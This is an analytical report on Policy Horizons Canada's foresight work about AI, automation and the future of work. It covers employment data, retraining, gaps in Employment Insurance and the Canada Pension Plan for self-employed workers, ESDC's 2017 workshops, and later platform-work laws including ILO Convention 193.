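Much more knowledge work is now exposed to automation than older studies suggested. Frenette and Frank estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of professionals in business, finance and the applied sciences were at high risk, but Mehdi and Frenette place accountants, economists and software engineers among the workers whose tasks AI might replace. Policy Horizons had warned in 2019, before the official estimates reflected it, that professional status would not protect people from automation.

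Few businesses have cut jobs after adopting AI. Of the 12 per cent that used AI in 2024–25, 6 per cent did so, or about 0.7 per cent of all businesses. Wyonch reports that 89.4 per cent of businesses that integrated AI in 2025 saw no related change in employment. These surveys give a corner shop the same weight as a bank, and they can miss vacancies that a firm decides not to fill. They may also miss AI that employees use on their own, since workers report AI use more often than businesses do.

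According to Public Policy Forum's *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy*, the strategy aims for 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034 and for up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031, but it contains little about job losses. Adoption is still far below the 60 per cent target. In 2026, 40 per cent of businesses said AI was not relevant to them. Unless some of them change their minds, all the remaining businesses would have to use AI to meet the target.

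Employment figures show no broad decline. Mehdi and Frenette compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with employment in December 2025. In the occupations where AI seemed most likely to replace workers, employment grew by about 10 per cent for men and 5 per cent for women, similar to growth in other occupations. This is evidence against large-scale jobless growth up to the end of 2025, but the data predate the more capable agents of 2026.

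Employment rose by about 5 per cent among people aged 15 to 29, while their population grew by 9 per cent. Among those aged 30 to 49, employment rose by 10 per cent and population by 11 per cent. But young people's job growth was similarly weak whether or not their occupations were exposed to AI, so something other than AI probably explains much of the weakness. AI is a better explanation in programming, where jobs overall grew about as fast as in other occupations but the number of coders under 30 stagnated. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* also cites the organization's own research, which found that employers were more likely to reduce junior roles because of AI adoption.

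The clearest warning concerns hiring. Bank of Canada staff used a statistical model to compare fully exposed occupations with unexposed ones. In 2015–19, unemployed people found work at a rate 2.2 percentage points lower in the fully exposed occupations, and by 2025 the gap was 13.9 points. The rate at which people left or lost jobs hardly differed. No real occupation is at either extreme, so the actual gaps are smaller. Between two occupations half the scale apart, the gap would have widened by about 6 points.

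Mehdi and Frenette found that job vacancies fell at similar rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI from late 2022 to late 2025. This is hard to explain if hiring was weak mainly because employers used AI instead of replacing people who left. The pandemic, high immigration and trade tensions with the United States also affected the labour market in these years. The effect of AI on jobs was still uncertain in September 2026, according to the Bank of Canada's *The AI transformation* (2026).

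### Policy Horizons' later work on AI

The first report of Policy Horizons' AI project, published in February 2025, gave jobs much less attention than the 2019 studies had. None of its ten insights was mainly about employment. One was that a lack of trust could slow the adoption of AI, which *Five Game Changers* had barely considered.

Policy Horizons Canada returned to the subject of work in one of four scenarios it published in 2026. It kept much of the earlier argument. In the scenario, most jobs are only partly automated, firms grow without adding staff, and AI and robots push down wages. But progress is uneven. Some organisations abandon AI after scandals, and others rehire the people they laid off. Small firms and new entrepreneurs benefit alongside large corporations. Productivity may disappoint, because when a person must review an AI system's output, the system can work only as fast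 as the reviewer.

The 2026 scenario also describes human-machine teamwork differently. In 2019 the analysts hoped that machines would take the routine tasks and leave people the creative ones, and they worried mainly that constant difficult work would cause stress. In the 2026 scenario, AI takes over more of the creative and stimulating work, while people spend tedious hours correcting its mistakes. Policy Horizons did not present this as a correction of its earlier reports, but it is a closer match than the 2019 account to what generative AI can do.

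### Skills and retraining

Policy Horizons expected online reputation to replace some certificates, and suggested in 2019 that "skills experience" might also replace work experience. In its example, someone who has never worked in a mine might operate a remote-controlled drill from a distant office better than an experienced miner, because the controls require different abilities.

Canadian employment data do not yet suggest that degrees have lost their value. Mehdi and Frenette found that employment among people with at least a bachelor's degree grew by 10 to 20 per cent between late 2022 and late 2025, while people with a high school education or less saw little or no growth. Part of the difference comes from the occupations each group works in. Employers may well both ask for a degree and test applicants' skills. Still, less educated workers have more reason to worry about a shift away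 from credentials than to welcome it, since they would have to prove their skills in a weaker job market.

The analysts were doubtful about retraining, writing that it might take substantial time and money and "may even prove impossible for some". In her 2019 presentation, Van der Elst said it could be "a bridge too far for certain people". This caution is reasonable, but Policy Horizons did not estimate how many people would fail to retrain or identify who they were. Frenette and Frank give some indication of who they might be, finding high automation risk among 14.6 per cent of workers aged 55 or older and 33.4 per cent of workers without any certificate, diploma or degree. Older workers may retire before automation reaches their jobs, an option that younger workers with little education do not have.

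Retraining also requires knowing what to teach. Van der Elst told Policy Options, a public policy magazine, in 2019 that the skills workers would need were "the biggest question". She explained that it is easier to picture the tasks a machine will take over than the abilities the remaining work will require. She expected a mixture of technical skills, leadership, creativity and care for others, but could not say how much of each. The federal government had already committed $225 million over four years to a Future Skills Centre and a Future Skills Council, which were to prepare the country for new kinds of work.

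By 2026 Policy Horizons had shifted its focus from one-time retraining to the possibility that people would have to keep learning throughout their careers as AI changed. Employers have begun to provide some of this training. Statistics Canada found that 32.0 per cent of businesses using AI had trained existing employees to work with it. The share was 68.1 per cent among those with 100 or more staff and 24.0 per cent among those with one to four. People who have lost their jobs, and graduates who cannot find a first one, must get training elsewhere and have enough income to live on while they complete it.

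## The social safety net and the work with Employment and Social Development Canada

In Canada, people who lose their jobs often depend on benefits they earned through those jobs. In 2016, Policy Horizons asked whether this arrangement could still work if lasting jobs became less common. Its analysts worked on the question with Employment and Social Development Canada in 2017.

### Employment as the norm

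Policy Horizons Canada described Canadian social policy as based on the premise that employment is the norm. A job pays wages and often gives access to Employment Insurance, sick leave, parental leave, training, a workplace pension and extra health insurance. Jobs also fund much of the system through income tax and contributions from workers and employers. If lasting jobs became scarcer, fewer people would qualify for benefits, and revenue would fall just as more people needed help.

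Costs would also move from firms to workers and the state. A company that replaces employees with freelancers or robots no longer pays its share of social insurance contributions. If a freelancer develops a repetitive strain injury, she bears the lost income herself, and the public health system pays for her treatment.

An annex to the longer 2016 report lists six assumptions behind existing policy, each with a suggested replacement:

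| Existing assumption | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Most Canadian jobs will stay much the same in number and kind | Both will change dramatically, with fewer full-time jobs and more virtual workers in a global market |
| The safety net is flexible and complete, though it may need stretching | New forms of work will test it, and it may have to change a great deal |
| Canada has strong labour protection on matters such as minimum wages and discrimination | That protection may cover international virtual work only in part |
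| Unions are in decline and belong to the industrial age | Organising still matters to virtual workers but will probably take new forms |
| Training and education lead to better-paid jobs | Workers may also need new kinds of credentials, a personal brand and skill in promoting themselves |
| A job is the best social policy | Jobs may not keep people out of poverty, so Canada will have to consider other ways to distribute income and benefits |

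The last assumption matters most for policy. As long as a job reliably brings income and insurance, a government can pursue many of its social aims by getting people into work. But if many jobs bring neither, an employment programme can place someone in a job and still leave that person poor and uninsured.

The replacement for the first assumption is a prediction, and later research gave it little support. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Federal labour standards protections for workers in non-standard work*, a background paper for a federal panel, cites a 2016 finding that non-standard work had made up slightly more than a third of total employment since the early 1990s. Non-standard work includes part-time, temporary and self-employed work. Most of its growth came before then, long before online platforms. The finding supports reform even without the prediction, because a system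 designed around permanent full-time jobs already fits a large minority of workers poorly.

### Three scenarios

The three scenarios in the 2016 report differ mainly in how well governments, platforms and workers cooperate.

In the patchwork scenario, governments rush out regulations that mostly fail, and outdated eligibility rules leave many people without a safety net. Workers with scarce skills do well. Companies sell private benefits to those who can afford them, and some platforms try to offer the career paths and colleagues that people would have in an ordinary workplace.

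In the race to the bottom, attempts at global cooperation fail. A few companies own most of the platforms and strongly influence pay. Some workers receive credits they can spend only in the company's virtual store. Access to the better platforms depends partly on ethnicity, sex and citizenship, and workers who try to organise risk losing access to work. Lower wages and uncollected taxes leave some countries' social programmes short of money.

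The coordinated response begins with a new labour movement. Countries, companies, platforms and unions gradually agree on a global framework for fair pay, and outside monitors enforce it. In some cases, shared digital systems calculate and transfer social insurance contributions and benefits across borders.

Canada does not solve the problem by itself in any of these scenarios. This makes sense for freelance work sold across borders, where a client can avoid one country's rules by hiring in another, but less sense for food delivery or ride-hailing, because a province can regulate local drivers without an international agreement.

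### The policy options

Policy Horizons suggested that Canada could rewrite its labour law instead of waiting for courts to fit new kinds of work into old categories. One possibility, under discussion in the European Union, was a third category for people who are formally self-employed but depend on a single employer for their work and income. This could give some protection to workers who now have none. However, according to a report for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, cited in the federal background paper, a new category might only shift the uncertainty. Officials would still have to decide who belonged in it, and employers could still face legal challenges.

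Another option was to replace the minimum wage with a minimum income. This would avoid the problem of applying an hourly wage to online piecework, since the government would need to know only a person's total earnings. The analysts acknowledged that a minimum income would need funding. They did not discuss the risk that clients might offer workers less if the government topped up low earnings.

Portable benefits would follow a worker from one contract to the next and cover the self-employed. Canada could instead attach benefits to citizenship, as it does with public health care, or support associations such as the US Freelancers Union, which offers members medical and dental insurance. These measures would help with illness or retirement but would not replace the income of someone who cannot find work. The analysts also counted their proposed credit bureau for online reputations as social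 policy.

To replace lost revenue, the government might tax larger firms on their robots, their use of bandwidth or the number of financial transactions they make. It could also rely more on consumption taxes and user fees. None of the proposed business taxes closely tracks job losses. For example, a video service uses a lot of bandwidth without replacing any workers, while accounting software that replaces ten clerks may use very little.

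The international options included compulsory minimum pay on platforms, adjusted to each country's cost of living, and global social insurance schemes under national regulators. These would be the hardest to achieve because they require agreement among countries that compete for the same work.

Policy Horizons Canada's *Five Game Changers* concentrated on revenue. If AI and gig workers replace employees, companies will contribute less to social programmes, and citizens may expect the government to make up the difference. Foreign platforms could make income tax even harder to collect across borders by refusing to share data. Consumption taxes could also become less reliable as people buy more digital goods and services, which are harder to monitor than physical ones. The paper suggested that this might lead to new tax treaties or fiercer competition between countries for the remaining revenue.

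### Who has EI and CPP

In the short 2016 scan, Policy Horizons Canada wrote that more self-employment "could leave many Canadians without government protections" such as EI and CPP. The statement is largely right about EI but wrong about CPP.

Under the 2018 rules described in the federal background paper, self-employed people who earned more than $3,500 a year contributed to the Canada Pension Plan. An employee and an employer each paid 4.95 per cent of the worker's earnings above that amount, up to a maximum, while a self-employed person paid the full 9.9 per cent. An employee who earned $50,000 would have paid about $2,300, and her employer would have paid the same. If she had been self-employed with the same earnings, she would have paid about $4,600 and built up the same pension.

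Self-employed workers are still covered by the Canada Pension Plan (CPP), but it costs them more because they pay both the employee and employer contributions. The plan receives the same amount as long as they earn as much as they would as employees and report it. The combined contribution rate has since risen to 11.9 per cent, and self-employed workers still pay all of it.

Self-employed people generally cannot claim regular Employment Insurance (EI) benefits when they run out of work. Since 2010 they have been able to opt in to EI special benefits, which cover maternity, parental leave, sickness and some kinds of family care. Those who opt in pay the same premium rate as employees, $1.66 per $100 of earnings in 2018, and must wait 12 months before claiming.

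The government estimated in 2012 that 318,900 people would opt in to the programme, but only 13,000 had registered by May 2013 and 19,400 by 2017, or about 6 per cent of the estimate. A 2016 evaluation found several reasons for the low enrolment. In 2012 about a third of self-employed workers earned too little to qualify, and only about a quarter had heard of the programme. Others already had insurance, did not think they needed the programme, or found it expensive or troublesome.

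Women made 95 per cent of the claims, mostly for maternity or parental benefits. This suggests that many people joined because they expected to have a child. When mainly people who expect to claim sign up for voluntary insurance, premiums must rise or the public must cover the loss. Voluntary portable benefits could have the same problem.

When an employee becomes a freelancer, the EI fund loses her premiums and her employer's, but it no longer has to insure her against unemployment. The fund may therefore stay in balance while covering fewer people.

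Not all gig workers are self-employed. If a company controls a worker's schedule and methods closely enough, the law may treat that person as an employee with full Employment Insurance and Canada Pension Plan coverage. Many disputes are about whether a company has wrongly classified an employee as a contractor.

### The 2017 Policy Innovation Hub

In October 2017, the Economic Policy Directorate and Innovation Lab of Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC) hosted a Policy Innovation Hub with Policy Horizons. The hub was a series of three half-day workshops on the changing nature of work. ESDC's *Changing Nature of Work* (2017) reports the results. Participants came from universities, think tanks, industry, labour organisations and government, but only federal participants returned for the third session.

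The first session was about possible futures. Organisers presented a set of technologies chosen by Policy Horizons and sorted them by their effect on workers. Some, such as robots, would take over parts of a job. Others, such as telepresence, would move work to another place, and a third group, including blockchain, would eliminate work. Participants then imagined themselves in the future of one of four sectors:

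- mining
- retail trade
- transportation and warehousing
- finance, insurance and real estate

They expected new jobs to appear, but perhaps not one for every job lost. They also thought that global bidding for online work could lower Canadian wages, and that people shut out of the formal economy might turn to barter or undeclared work. From these discussions they identified five types of worker who might become important clients of government:

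- **Gig workers** earn money from temporary tasks or contracts, often through a platform.
- **Teleworkers** work for an employer based in another region or country.
- **New employees** have ordinary full-time or part-time jobs, but under the conditions of the future.
- **Forced-out workers** have lost a job and cannot get back into the labour market.
- **Excluded individuals** never form a lasting connection with it, by choice or after failed attempts.

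In the second session, participants invented a person of one of these types and considered what that person, their family and their community would need. The organisers identified four areas of vulnerability from the first two sessions. Work could become constantly unstable, whereas the safety net insures people against occasional breaks. Education and experience might no longer protect workers from losing their jobs. Governments could lose the ability to fund social programmes and regulate working conditions. Having a job might no longer give people a sense of belonging.

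The third session produced more than a hundred ideas. Two of the four groups looked for ways to meet the challenges already identified, and the other two examined broader approaches, such as a basic income or free public services in place of cash. The ideas included portable insurance, coaching for job seekers, 3D-printed houses and a limit on executives' pay. Others were to let people pay taxes with volunteer hours and to reserve part of the work done by robots for social purposes.

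Many of the proposals resemble those in the 2016 report, including portable benefits, a tax on robots, a minimum income and international labour standards. The resemblance is weak evidence for the proposals, because Policy Horizons helped run the workshops and supplied some of the material.

### The relevancy gap

The organisers gave participants a concept from Policy Horizons called the relevancy gap, the mismatch that grows when a policy stays the same while the conditions it was designed for change. In a hypothetical example, a training programme accepts only permanent full-time staff. At first, 800 of every 1,000 workers qualify, so the programme leaves out 20 per cent. Some years later, permanent full-time jobs have declined and only 600 qualify. The programme now leaves out 40 per cent, although nobody has cut its budget or changed its rules.

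This idea is useful because officials usually review programmes when they change them, and a relevancy gap grows when they do nothing. But to measure a gap, they need to know more than how many people the rules exclude. Some of the 400 excluded workers may not need training, and some of the 600 who qualify may never hear of the programme. The voluntary EI benefits, for example, are open to many self-employed people but reach very few of them.

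A programme can also have a gap in coverage from the beginning. According to the federal background paper, about 71 per cent of Canadian employees had permanent full-time jobs, so a programme limited to such jobs would have excluded about 29 per cent. Officials would need figures for several years to show that the gap was growing.

### What the workshops could show

The organisers did not rank the ideas, estimate their costs, or assess them for novelty, usefulness, impact or feasibility. The long list therefore shows the range of possible responses but gives no reason to prefer any of them.

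On feedback forms, all participants said the sessions had met or exceeded their expectations, and most had learned something they could apply in their work. A few questioned whether the exercise could lead to concrete outcomes. Another participant objected that most discussions had treated employers as "monolithic" and eager to lay people off. This is a serious weakness in an exercise about future employment, because large employers can often afford to retrain staff and may have reasons to keep them.

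One participant distinguished in their notes between two problems that need different remedies. Gig workers' incomes vary from day to day and year to year, so they need flexible programmes. If AI suddenly eliminated many jobs in one industry, the safety net would need enough spare capacity to handle a very bad year or two. Another participant suggested that Employment Insurance should top up the earnings of people whose hours fall for part of the year, even if they never lose all their work.

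ESDC called the workshops a beginning and said it needed to test the findings with clients and other interested groups. It announced no changes to EI or to any skills programme.

### Citation and influence

The clearest citation of the 2016 report is in the Changing Workplaces Review, a study that the Government of Ontario commissioned on the province's employment standards and labour relations laws. The review cited Policy Horizons three times in a chapter on economic pressures and reproduced a passage from the report's summary, including its misdated forecast for 2015, a year that had already passed.

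The effect on Ontario law is much harder to see. The reviewers recommended extending employment standards to dependent contractors, who are formally independent but rely economically on one client. The idea long predated Policy Horizons' work. The legal scholar Harry Arthurs had argued for similar treatment in collective bargaining in the 1960s. Ontario's 2017 reform acted against misclassification but did not widen the definition of an employee to include dependent contractors.

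The Mowat Centre, a Toronto think tank, is more visible than Policy Horizons at the federal level. In its report *Working Without a Net*, Johal and Thirgood (2016) also questioned whether Canada's social programmes suited new forms of work. The background paper lists their report in its selected bibliography but nothing by Policy Horizons. Sunil Johal later chaired the panel for which officials wrote the background paper.

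The Expert Panel on Modern Federal Labour Standards (2019) recommended that federal labour law define an employee and that the government explore portable benefits. The introductory chapter of its report cites the Mowat Centre but not Policy Horizons. The panel was more cautious about the future than Policy Horizons, observing that many worries about work concerned what might happen rather than what was happening. Its recommendations applied to industries such as banking and telecommunications, which employ about 5 per cent of Canada's labour force.

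The similarity between the proposals does not show who influenced whom. Policy Horizons had drawn on a 2015 Mowat Centre paper by Johal and Noah Zon when it set out the choice between extending the existing system and transforming it. Both organisations also used American ideas about portable benefits.

Contact with ESDC continued after the workshops. In *Five Game Changers*, Policy Horizons thanked an employee in the department's human resources branch and two officials from Ontario's Cabinet Office. They helped with the report, but the acknowledgement does not show that their departments used it. In 2021 the federal government asked for submissions on how to update labour protections. Its invitation, quoted in *Protecting Canada's Vulnerable Workforce in a Digital Age* (2021), covered everyone on short-term contracts for specific tasks, whether or not they used a platform. The quoted wording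 closely matches what Policy Horizons had called task-based work but does not mention the organisation.

The 2017 workshops remain the best evidence that ESDC used Policy Horizons' work. The department used the organization's concepts to discuss future programmes, but the public record does not connect that discussion to a particular decision.

### EI reform and platform work

The federal government consulted on Employment Insurance reform in 2021 and 2022, including coverage for gig workers and the self-employed. By the end of 2025 it had not opened regular benefits to the self-employed in general, so the main gap that Policy Horizons had identified remained.

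Provinces have done more for platform workers. British Columbia introduced minimum standards for ride-hailing and delivery workers in September 2024, and Ontario's Digital Platform Workers' Rights Act took effect in July 2025. Both set a minimum rate of pay for time spent on an assignment, but not for time spent waiting for one. They cover local services but not online freelancers.

In Ontario, the labour ministry also set up an advisory panel to study whether a portable health plan could work there, according to The Globe and Mail's *Instead of Creating Vulnerability, Benefits Should Follow the Worker in Canada*.

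On 12 June 2026, ten years after Policy Horizons proposed coordination, the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention 193, the first binding international treaty on platform work. The European Public Law Organization (EPLO, 2026) reported 406 votes in favour, 8 against and 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the convention covers pay, safety, social security, the use of algorithms to manage workers and the correct classification of employees.

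ILO Convention No 193 applies to both online work and local services, and to both employees and the self-employed, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026). The legal analysis *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)* notes that governments may adapt some of the protections to a worker's employment status, so a freelancer will not necessarily receive all the protections an employee does.

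The convention is the closest real counterpart to the coordinated response in the 2016 scenarios, but it binds only countries that ratify it. Most Canadian workers come under provincial labour law, so even if Canada ratified the convention, the provinces would have to do much of the work to implement it.
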